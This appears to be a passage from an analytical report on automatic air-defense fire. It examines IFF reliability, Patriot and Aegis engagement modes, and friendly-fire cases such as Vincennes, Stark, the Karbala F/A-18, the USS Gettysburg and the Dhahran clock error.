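Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of friendly aircraft never reply (f) and that each of the others has a 20 percent chance of failing to answer any given query (p). After one query, 21.6 percent of friendly aircraft have not replied. This falls to 2.8 percent after three queries and 2 percent after ten, and further queries do not reduce it.

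If 2 percent of the 41,000 coalition sorties in Iraq in 2003 had had a lasting fault, 820 friendly flights would have been silent. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so about 99 percent of the silent tracks would have been friendly. Crews have other evidence, but it must be very good to justify a rule that treats silence as hostile.

### From evidence to a label

The U.S. Army's 1987 Patriot manual gives a battery two separate settings, one for identification and one for engagement. Each can be automatic or not, which gives four combinations.

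| Identification | Engagement | What a person must do before a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | Nothing |
| Manual | Automatic | Label the track |
| Automatic | Semi-automatic | Order the shot |
| Manual | Semi-automatic | Label the track and order the shot |

The second combination has a person make the judgment most likely to kill a friend, but this takes time. If an operator needs 15 seconds to consider each track (an invented figure), 50 tracks take more than 12 minutes. During that time, most tracks would keep their initial labels.

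The manual lists six labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. "True friend" presumably means that the aircraft has given a valid coded reply, and "assumed friend" seems to mean that it was judged friendly from weaker signs.

The Army keeps the points for each sign classified, so the following values are invented. An aircraft earns 100 points for a valid coded reply, 40 for flying inside a safe-return corridor, 20 for a correct civil code and 20 for departing from friendly airspace. It loses 30 points for coming from enemy territory, 20 for high speed and 10 for failing to answer any query. An aircraft with a total of 40 or more is a friend or assumed friend, one with −40 or less is hostile, and one in between is unknown. The last column applies the weapons control status.

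| Track | Points | Label | Status under which the computer may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter returning from enemy territory in the corridor, IFF working | 100 + 40 − 30 = 110 | Friend | None |
| The same fighter, transponder dead | 40 − 30 − 10 = 0 | Unknown | Free |
| The same fighter, transponder dead, fast and outside the corridor | −30 − 20 − 10 = −60 | Hostile | Free or tight |
| Airliner from a friendly airport | 20 + 20 = 40 | Assumed friend | None |
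| Airliner from an enemy country's airport | 20 − 30 = −10 | Unknown | Free |

The third row shows a weakness in adding points for each sign that an aircraft is hostile. Adding points is sound when the signs are independent, but battle damage can disable a friendly aircraft's transponder, force the pilot out of the corridor and make him hurry home, so the score counts the same damage three times.

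The following invented figures illustrate the error of treating the signs as independent. Suppose that every enemy is silent but only 5 percent of friends are, and that 90 percent of enemies fly outside the corridor but only 10 percent of friends do. Silence is then 20 times as common among enemies as among friends, and flying outside the corridor is 9 times as common. If the signs were independent, the combination would be 180 times as common among enemies. But if half of all silent friends have also left the corridor, it is only 36 times as common. With one enemy for every hundred friendly aircraft, the chance that a silent track outside the corridor is an enemy is then about 26 percent, whereas the independent calculation gives 64 percent. Any scoring system that ignores shared causes will likewise overestimate the chance that a damaged friendly aircraft is an enemy.

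### What each status does with an unknown aircraft

Weapons control status sets when a unit may fire on an aircraft. Under "free", the unit may fire on any aircraft not identified as friendly, while under "tight" it may fire only on those identified as hostile. "Hold" allows fire only in self-defense or on a direct order.

The choice of status matters most for aircraft labeled unknown, which tend to include airliners and aircraft with failed transponders. In the hypothetical case of 820 silent friendly flights, a free status over the whole theater would have exposed all of them to automatic fire whenever they came within range. If 5 percent of them had been scored as hostile (also a hypothetical figure), a tight status would have exposed 41, and a hold status none.

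A tight status also lets through every enemy aircraft classified as unknown. An enemy aircraft may be classified this way if it flies down a corridor at moderate speed, so the status works best where the defense has a second way to check unknown aircraft, such as a fighter patrol.

### Why missile labels bypass these rules

Weapons control status regulates fire at aircraft. Crews usually treat incoming missiles under separate rules because a missile has no pilot to protect and carries no transponder, and friendly forces seldom fire missiles toward their own bases. There may also be too little time to ask anyone. Once the computer has classified a track as an incoming missile, that classification is therefore enough to treat it as hostile.

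If a friendly aircraft is misclassified as a missile, the rules written to protect aircraft no longer apply to it. In 2003 Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, which amounted to a theater-wide hold, but this did not protect the two allied jets that the computer had labeled as missiles. Because the hold did not apply to the Tornado, only a valid IFF reply from its transponder could still have protected it.

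Commanders could narrow the exception by keeping the aircraft rules in force until a track does something no aircraft can do. That would work for ballistic missiles, because of their speed, but not for cruise missiles or slower anti-radiation missiles, unless the defense had another source for identifying aircraft.

### Mode 4 in Iraq

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the 2003 war. The Board was not surprised, because many training exercises had shown the same problem, but it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The public summary gives no failure rate and does not distinguish faulty transponders from wrong keys or faulty interrogators. The full report is classified.

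The finding is still strong evidence, because the panel heard from the Navy's IFF engineers, the National Security Agency and analysts who had studied the shootdowns, and it had little reason to exaggerate. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding protection that does not depend on it, such as safe-return corridors.

The Board's second finding was about the shared air picture, the combined display of tracks from many radars. Commanders tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft routinely exchanged tracks and agreed on which was which. The Board judged that the forces were "a long way from that vision" and that a Patriot battery could be very much alone. Rules were probably an obstacle as well as technology, since one briefing to the panel covered a ban on moving data in and out of the theater and regulations that limited the matching of tracks.

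### Iran Air flight 655

On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The captain ordered the shot, so the engagement was not automatic. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, 27 minutes late on a short flight to Dubai.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the Aegis system's recorded data with what the crew remembered and reported.

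| | What the system recorded | What sailors reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A civil code, 6760 | Also a military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing until the missiles struck | Descending toward the ship |
| Speed | Normal for an airliner | Increasing |

The investigators thought the military code came from another aircraft. A sailor had placed an IFF query window over the airliner when it first appeared near Bandar Abbas. The window did not follow the track, so it probably stayed over the airfield and picked up the reply of a military aircraft on the ground. The equipment received both replies correctly, but a person attached the military reply to the airliner.

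The altitude reports are harder to explain. The investigation suggested that stress and a fixed expectation of attack led sailors to misread their screens. Later writers have offered another explanation. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a track number, and the system merged the two under the frigate's number. The Vincennes' old number was then assigned to a different aircraft, which was descending, so anyone who asked about that number would have received the other aircraft's data.

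The display made either mistake more likely. It showed altitude only as a number on a small readout and did not indicate whether it was rising or falling, so a sailor had to remember the previous figure. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended putting altitude on the ship's large screens.

Even with accurate reports, the civil code would not have proved that the aircraft was civil. An Iranian fighter could have sent one, and American intelligence had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas. The airliner also did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that it could not receive. The best evidence that it was civil was its steady climb inside a published airway, but the captain did not have that information in the roughly three minutes and 40 seconds he had to decide. The captain of the Sides, watching the same aircraft,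 judged that it was not a threat.

A computer following an Aegis doctrine statement with an altitude condition would have used the recorded altitude, which was correct, and on that point would probably have done better than the crew. But if the statement had relied on the identity the crew had entered, the computer would have repeated their error.

### The frigate Hessen and an American drone

In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen, protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Both missiles suffered technical faults and fell into the sea. The German defense ministry said the crew had asked allied forces in the area about the drone before firing but could not identify it. The drone was reportedly not sending an IFF reply, and press reports linked it to an American operation separate from the missions protecting the ships.

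The inquiry to allies indicates that people made the decision. Lack of time is also a weak excuse, because a Reaper flying at roughly 300 km/h needs eight minutes to cover 40 km. The crew appear to have used some of that time to ask the right question, but the answer was wrong because those allies did not know about the drone. Changing the ship's own equipment would not have corrected that.

### USS Gettysburg

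Ten months later, also in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on December 21, 2024 (December 22 local time). The first struck a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

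According to the investigation, the commanding officer decided to fire, so the shots were not automatic. Houthi forces had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the ships that night, and the crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The crew had tagged both jets "unknown", believing that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have corrected that belief. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that members of the watch told investigators IFF failed often. Sometimes the display was out of date, sometimes it omitted Mode 5 replies, and sometimes the ship did not match replies to the tracks it shared with other ships. Link 16, a radio data network on which friendly aircraft report their own positions, had been unreliable for weeks, and Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three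 hours that evening.

Some of the ship's crew had known about these faults for some time, but the Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the operators on duty when the ship fired were unaware of the IFF malfunction. They took the lack of an IFF reply as evidence about the aircraft, when it was partly a result of their own faulty equipment. With a plain warning on the display that IFF was not working, they would have known that a missing reply meant little.

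Other sources of help were also missing:

- The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage to land a helicopter, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
- The radar on the E-2D warning aircraft overhead was having problems.
- The Gettysburg commanded the strike group's air defense but had taken no part in planning that day's strikes, and had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.
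- A call of "stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators nevertheless judged the decision wrong on the information available to the captain, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". The U.S. Navy's summary stresses the lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody in the room challenged the captain hard enough. Both explanations can be true, because the faults produced the "unknown" label and people then misidentified the contact as a cruise missile.

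The dangerous label here is "unknown", because an anti-ship missile doesn't reply to identification signals either. If an automatic doctrine statement like the invented example above had been active, and the jets had been low, fast and flying toward the ship, the same failure could have led the system to fire on them without the captain's order. There is no public indication that such a statement was active that night.

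### Shootdowns since the Gettysburg

Later cases add less than their number suggests, because in most of them nobody has established publicly which weapon fired or in which mode.

Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, local time, during the U.S. campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, which could mean missile batteries or fighters. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites press reports of preliminary findings that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles. If so, a pilot made the mistake, and the case has no bearing on automatic ground defenses. But 19FortyFive's *The End of 104-0* cites other reports that blamed surface-to-air missiles. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA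 foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) gives a count from U.S. congressional researchers that establishes friendly fire as the cause of the losses, but not which weapon was used.

In February 2026, the U.S. military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, that turned out to belong to U.S. Customs and Border Protection. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) quotes a government statement that the drone had been "seemingly threatening" and inside military airspace. According to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*, the border agency had not told the Pentagon that the drone would be there. Neither report says whether a person fired the laser. The Hessen incident also involved a missing message between two organizations on the same side.

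On December 25, 2024, three days after the Gettysburg incident, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet bound for Grozny, in southern Russia, crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded close to the jet, and he mentioned a Ukrainian drone in the area and technical faults in the air defense system. He did not explain how the air defense crew had identified the airliner, or whether a person or a computer had launched the missiles. Grozny was under drone attack that morning, so the danger was probably like the one in Iran in 2020, when air defenses were on alert beside an airport that was still open.

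### How weak the identity limit is

Identification has the worst record of the limits covered so far. Sector boundaries and speed conditions depend on the defender's own heading and radar, but identification depends on equipment, keys and messages that belong to others. Identification is also often the last condition protecting a friendly jet, as it was for the returning fighter in the invented Aegis example.

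The coded exchange failed in only some of these incidents. A broken transponder contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, and faulty IFF equipment contributed to the Gettysburg's shots. The Vincennes received the replies correctly, but a sailor probably assigned one to the wrong track. In the Hessen and Texas laser incidents, another headquarters had the information, but it did not reach the people who fired.

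As with closed sectors, nobody publishes the number of aircraft that the limit saved. Mode 4 worked badly in 2003, yet Patriot units shot down only two allied aircraft. Most aircraft were safe because they never came near a battery or never resembled a missile, but some must have been safe because their transponders replied.

These cases are only indirect evidence about automatic fire, because people ordered the shots from the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and apparently the Hessen. A computer would not have felt the stress that the Vincennes crew did, but on the Gettysburg it would have lacked the same reply. A person has the advantage of being able to doubt a label, but only if they know the equipment is unreliable and have time to ask.

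### What Mode 5 and shared air pictures have changed

Mode 5 should reduce passing failures, because its signals resist jamming and its replies collide less often. By the earlier formula, though, the benefit after several queries is modest. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that Mode 5 cuts the chance of a passing failure from 20 percent to 5 percent per query. After three queries, the share of friendly aircraft still silent falls from 2.8 percent to 2.0 percent. Halving the lasting faults would lower it to 1.8 percent, even without a better signal. Keeping keys current, transponders working and replies visible on the display helps at least as much as a better code.

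The Gettysburg had Mode 5, but its crew said the display did not show it, among other faults. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected ships across the fleet. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies. Neither gave a failure rate before or after the repairs.

Shared air pictures have improved since 2003, at least in doctrine and procurement. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) makes setting up and maintaining links with other services and allied forces a standard task of air defense units. The Army also developed IBCS, a command network that combines tracks from Patriot and other radars, and approved it for full production in 2023. Such a network might have given the battery that shot down the Tornado the wider air picture it lacked.

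A second source of identity is valuable if it fails independently of the first. If IFF misses 2 percent of friendly aircraft and a data link independently misses 5 percent (invented figures), both will miss the same aircraft one time in a thousand. On the Gettysburg, both had been failing for weeks, so the chance that both would miss the same aircraft was far higher. A network can also spread a wrong label quickly, and merging tracks from two ships may have added to the confusion on the Vincennes.

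Neither improvement covers every aircraft. Airliners will not carry military keys, and many small drones carry no transponder. To identify these aircraft, a defense still has to rely on flight plans, civil codes and open lines to air traffic control. Information of this kind did not reach the unit that fired on flight 752.

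## Switching automatic fire on and off

Limits on place, behavior and identity apply only while a defense is able to fire. Somebody has to switch the system into and out of that state. People have died because a system was not in the state its crew or commanders thought it was in.

### The states and the settings behind them

A defense moves between roughly six states.

| State | What the system does | What must happen before it fires |
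|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | The crew starts the equipment and chooses a mode |
| Standby | Stays powered and ready to start | An operator switches it to an operating mode |
| Tracking only | Follows objects and displays them | Someone releases the weapons |
| Semi-automatic | Also sorts targets and recommends shots | A person orders each shot |
| Automatic | Also fires at tracks inside the engagement envelope | Nothing more |
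| Hold fire | Keeps tracking but does not launch | Someone lifts the order |

Real equipment doesn't always fit these terms neatly. Phalanx's manual mode, for example, is semi-automatic as defined here, because the gun recommends the target. "Standby" can refer to a whole weapon or only part of it. A Patriot crew can put its launchers in standby while the radar and computer go on tracking and choosing targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency stop for a particular target, but it is easy to confuse with the weapons control status "hold", which restricts fire at aircraft across a whole area.

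Crews often put the system in the tracking-only state by blocking the weapons and leaving everything else running. An Aegis captain does this by keeping the Fire Inhibit Switch on red.

A Patriot battery can launch by itself only if its engagement mode is automatic, at least one launcher is ready, and a track qualifies.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What happens when a track qualifies |
|---|---|---|
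| Semi-automatic | Standby | Nothing, until the crew readies a launcher and orders the shot |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The computer recommends a shot and waits |
| Automatic | Standby | The computer waits for a launcher |
| Automatic | Ready | The computer fires |

If the mode is automatic and the launchers are in standby, only the launcher setting prevents the shot. Whoever readies a launcher at that moment also fires it, intentionally or not. Turning the Aegis key has the same effect when an Auto-Special statement is active and a track already meets its conditions. The officer in Scharre's demonstration knew this and used the key as a trigger.

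### Who may order a change

On Aegis ships, the captain or a delegate named in writing decides whether to activate weapons doctrine. Some other ships have spread authority more widely. On the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the captain had designated a tactical action officer in writing, and the executive officer had written authority to direct that officer in an emergency. Sailors at the fire-control consoles operated the Phalanx gun. Such an arrangement saves time if at least one of these people notices the danger.

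In a Patriot battery's control van, a tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). At the battalion's command post, a tactical director gives orders to several batteries. According to Hawley, an Air Force authority above the battalion can permit engagements. The people who choose different settings can therefore be many miles apart.

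### Stopping a shot

A Patriot operator can veto an automatic shot before launch or by aborting the missile in flight. In American air defense, the order "cease fire" stops new launches at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue, whereas "hold fire" also requires the crew to destroy missiles in flight if it can.

The time available for a veto depends mostly on the weapon. Suppose an operator needs 12 seconds (an invented figure) to notice a mistake, decide and press the button. The operator could abort an interceptor that flies for 20 seconds, but could not stop a two-second Phalanx burst, and nobody can recall the rounds. With Phalanx, a veto must nearly always come before the gun fires, so the choice of mode matters more than the crew's reactions.

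### USS Stark

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at Stark in the central Persian Gulf. Stark did not fire back. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official investigation, of which the U.S. Navy (2018) provides a redacted copy. His team reconstructed these events:

| Local time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves the combat information center for the toilet without telling the officers on watch |
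| 8:58 | Stark's radar detects the aircraft, and the captain goes to his cabin |
| 9:05 | The aircraft turns toward the ship from about 60 km away, and nobody in the center notices |
| 9:07 | The aircraft fires its first missile. The tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 9:08 | The aircraft fires its second missile. The crew sends two radio warnings and arms the chaff launchers |
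| 9:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The crew had about four minutes after the aircraft turned and about two after the first launch. That was probably enough time to change a gun's mode, since a sailor armed the chaff launchers in about 45 seconds. But the Phalanx operator was away and nobody was running the weapons control console. The officer who went to run it had to ask the executive officer, who was sitting there, to move.

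Accounts differ on the gun's state. Three days after the attack, the captain told reporters that the crew was switching it from manual, its usual mode, to automatic when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. According to a 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the gun was turned off and then placed in standby at 9:08. Sharp's team found that it was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody switched it even to manual.

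Sharp's finding is the most reliable because his team questioned the watch under formal procedures and called in technical specialists to establish each system's mode, whereas the captain had been in his cabin. It also helps explain a puzzle in the first press reports. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, an unnamed official said that a gun in manual would not have fired but should have sounded alarms. A gun in standby might have done neither, although Phalanx searched for targets even in standby, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article.

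If the captain believed what he told reporters, he thought the gun was one step closer to firing than it was. He believed the whole ship was in readiness condition III Yellow, but the tactical action officer and the weapons control officer believed it was in III White, a lower state. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, this is why the weapons control officer had not set up his console.

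Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended Stark without the ship taking the first hit. But he also found that the gun had been intermittently failing one of its tests because of a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it for eight weeks, partly because they wrongly believed they could fire it for calibration only in approved gunnery areas.

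The missiles also came from 330 degrees relative to the bow, 30 degrees left of straight ahead, and the ship did not turn. Stark's gun was mounted toward the stern. If it was centered on dead astern and could turn 150 degrees to either side, as NavWeaps describes, its blocked arc began at 330 degrees. Switching to automatic would have removed the need for an operator, but the crew might also have had to turn the ship.

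The captain had a reason to avoid automatic mode, because Iraqi aircraft flew over the Gulf regularly and the Navy treated them as friendly. But a crew could prepare to fire without it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, when an Iraqi Mirage approached the USS Coontz three days earlier, the destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. These steps shortened the time needed to fire but left the decision to a person.

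### USS Gravely

The Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely stopped a Houthi cruise missile in January 2024, but the Navy does not appear to have said publicly whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode.

Against a missile a little slower than sound, the gun has about 18 seconds between ranking its targets and opening fire. An alert operator in manual mode could approve a shot in that time, so the timing does not show which mode the gun was in. Automatic mode is more likely, because the Navy designed the gun to work that way and the ship's crew expected attacks, but this is an inference. The intercept is good evidence that the gun, unlike Stark's, was in some operating mode with working equipment.

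### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the engagement mode in automatic. With that combination of settings, readying a launcher also fires it.

Just after midnight on April 2, a Patriot missile destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala, killing him as he flew back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in The Washington Post, describes the investigation summary that U.S. Central Command released in December 2004. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives an earlier version from unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had traveled with the battery that fired but left before the shootdown. Hawley, who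 later led a review of the human errors for the Army, gives a third version.

| | Central Command's summary | Riggs's sources | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crews saw | A jet that two batteries and the command post mistook for a missile | A jet that appeared as a ballistic missile aimed at the battery | A false ballistic missile track caused by radar interference |
| The order | The command post ordered two missiles launched | An officer at the command post ordered the launchers "up to operate" | The tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready" |
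| What caused the launch | The order | An automated sequence that the order set off | Automatic mode, once a launcher was ready |
| Discipline | None warranted, according to a spokeswoman | Not covered | A board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |

In all three versions, the crews believed they faced a ballistic missile, which the rules allowed them to engage. The versions differ on whether the track came from the jet. Hawley thinks no real object produced it. The interceptor, a type with its own radar seeker, searched for a missile that didn't exist and found White's aircraft instead. If he is right, IFF might not have helped, because the jet's reply would have given its own position, which might not have matched the false track.

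The disagreement about the order matters more. If Central Command's summary is exact, an officer decided to fire on bad information, and the mode made little difference. If Hawley is right, the tactical director wanted only to prepare and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic or forgot it under pressure, so nobody decided to fire.

Both versions of the order could be honest descriptions of the same words. Hawley calls the directive "tantamount to an order to engage", and the writer of a short summary might have reported it as one. Hawley's version has more detail and explains why a launch would follow an order to get ready. Riggs's sources described much the same sequence in February 2004, before Central Command published anything. Their anonymity weakens the evidence, but their account matches Hawley's on an odd technical detail, which makes an unintended launch more likely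 than a deliberate one.

The rest of the official record neither confirms nor rules this out. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no further detail. An unintended launch would fit that finding, but so would several other mistakes. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators could not replay the engagement. The accounts of discipline are compatible if Central Command rejected the board's recommendation.

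The board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the interceptors after launch and criticized him for not doing so. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight. According to Riggs, the crew could have called up more data on the track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had looked. A veto after launch depended on this check, which the crews had expected to make before launch.

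Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, avoided the same mistake. Riggs reports that the battery's display showed White's flight lead, in a second F/A-18, change from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited and examined the data first. Since they could wait, the battery was presumably in semi-automatic mode or still had its launchers in standby, though Riggs does not say which.

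Commanders could have had their second look by keeping the launchers ready and switching the engagement mode to semi-automatic. The computer would then have waited for a person to approve the shot, even after a hasty order to ready the launchers. Semi-automatic mode is slower, which is why Hawley accepts automation against ballistic missiles. However, standby also takes time, because someone must notice the track and ready a launcher. It delayed the shot about as much as a human decision would have, but it did not guarantee that anyone had decided to fire.

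### Does automatic mode ever switch itself off?

U.S. policy tells commanders to limit the time and area in which a weapon engages targets. In the public record, time limits appear only as orders, which last until someone changes them. No public account of Aegis, SSDS, Phalanx, Patriot or Iron Dome appears to describe a timer that ends automatic mode, but a timer could exist in one of these systems, since most detailed operating instructions are not public.

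Patriot's review period and its delay before recording a miss are timers, but each applies only to a single engagement. When either runs out, the system moves closer to firing and the battery stays in automatic mode.

The best-documented way to limit automatic fire in time is to turn it on only when a threat is expected, as Captain Galluch did with his Aegis weapons doctrine. A commander could also have the order for automatic fire expire at the end of each watch, so that the next team has to renew it.

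Limiting the hours reduces the risk in direct proportion:

expected false engagements = false engagements per hour in automatic × hours in automatic

Suppose a ship would average one false engagement per 10,000 hours of automatic operation (all figures here are invented). If it kept automatic fire on for all 1,440 hours of a 60-day patrol, it would expect 0.14 false engagements. If it switched to automatic only for ten two-hour alerts, it would expect 0.002. But if one attack in ten came without a recognized warning, the ship would meet that attack outside automatic mode, as Stark did.

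A timer could switch off automatic mode in case the crew forgot. If a crew left the mode on after a two-hour alert and the next watch noticed ten hours later, it would have been on for six times as long as the captain intended. A two-hour timer would prevent this, but it could run out during a raid, so it would need a loud warning and a quick way to renew it.

### The clock at Dhahran

A system can also have a time limit that no one wrote down. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the computer counted time.

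After the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next. It then processed only echoes from a small window around that position, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud. Otherwise, the system had no confirmed target to engage in any mode.

The prediction depended on time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply by one-tenth. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's figures imply that each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. A clock that had run for 100 hours had counted 3.6 million ticks, so

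time error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

window shift = time error × speed of the target

GAO's table gives the error and the shift for different running times. The last column is calculated from Israeli data, which showed a 20 percent shift after 8 hours.

| Hours of continuous operation | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
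| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the tracking window has shifted by 50 percent, the target is at its edge, and Army officials told GAO that Patriot would not track a Scud beyond that point. This limited continuous operation to about 20 hours in practice, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

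The distances in the table imply a target moving at about 2,000 meters per second, faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 meters per second) that GAO gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would still be about 575 meters, far outside the window. GAO does not explain why the rounding errors did not cancel. If the computer had rounded two successive times in the same way, subtracting one from the other would have removed nearly all of the error, so the software must have used the less accurate conversion in only part of the calculation.

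Nobody had told the crew about a 20-hour limit. The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for days. The Army received the Israeli data on February 11, two weeks before the attack, but officials assumed that other units did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. The officials did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking.

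On February 16, the Army released software that corrected the error. On February 21, it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how many hours that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

The crew could have removed the error by turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours over 100 hours would have required 12 restarts and put the system out of action for at most 18 minutes. Six batteries protected the airfields and seaports of Dhahran, so they could probably have taken turns restarting. If the warning of February 21 had given a limit in hours, the crew would have had four days to act on it.

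GAO's explanation of the error is well supported. Its staff checked the Army's analysis against the programs and machine instructions, and Army officials generally agreed with the facts. There is less direct evidence of the attack itself, because Patriot had no built-in recorder and American commanders had decided not to connect external ones, fearing that they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data revealed the shift.

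## Who changes the limits, and how supervision weakens

The Army fixed the clock error at Dhahran with new software, but a crew could have cleared it from inside the van by restarting the computer. Engineers, theater commanders, unit staffs and operators can likewise each change many of the limits on automatic fire, and changes made closer to the weapon usually get less checking.

### Four levels of change

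| Level | Example | Who approves it | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software build | The Patriot upgrade that followed the 2003 war | The Army, in a formal release decision | Operational tests with crews |
| Theater order | The 2003 order that Patriot units get permission for every shot | The Air Force authority over air defense | None described in public |
| Unit procedure | A ship's doctrine statements | The captain | Trial runs with the weapons locked |
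| Console setting | Switching a battery to automatic mode | The officers on duty, under their standing orders | Their own judgment |

Software sets the outer bounds for the other levels. A Phalanx operator, for example, can adjust the gun's speed limits only within a range that the designers chose. A mistake in a new build reaches every unit that installs it, which is a good reason to test new builds slowly. A console setting, by contrast, takes seconds to change and affects one unit.

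Since September 8, 2026, Pentagon rules have required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules cover the department's software in general and are not specific to firing limits.

A limit can pass through all four levels unchanged, as did the criteria that led Patriot to label a British Tornado an anti-radiation missile in 2003. Engineers had programmed broad criteria into the system. In McCarthy's account, battalion headquarters could normally have sent the battery narrower ones over the data link. With the link down, headquarters could still have read them out over the radio relay for the crew to type into the console. The headquarters running the war could have ordered every battery to enter narrower criteria. McCarthy faults both headquarters, but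 he worked from published reports, which do not show whether anyone at either one had narrower values ready or knew they were safe to use.

Theater orders are quick to issue and can last for years. In 2017, Hawley wrote that restrictions like the Air Force's 2003 order on Patriot were still in place, 14 years after the emergency that prompted that order.

### Hawley's study of Patriot

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help because 18 percent of engagements in Iraq had been wrong. He said his crews faced "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Several boards of inquiry had already examined the mistaken shootdowns step by step, but Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached a point where such mistakes were almost bound to happen.

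Hawley's team spent the summer and fall reading the boards' documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate. Hawley set out the result in 2007 as a chain of causes that began years before the war:

1. Designers automated much of the engagement without working out which tasks this left to the operators, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation".
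2. A series of operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and the findings did not reach the crews' training, tactics or standing procedures.
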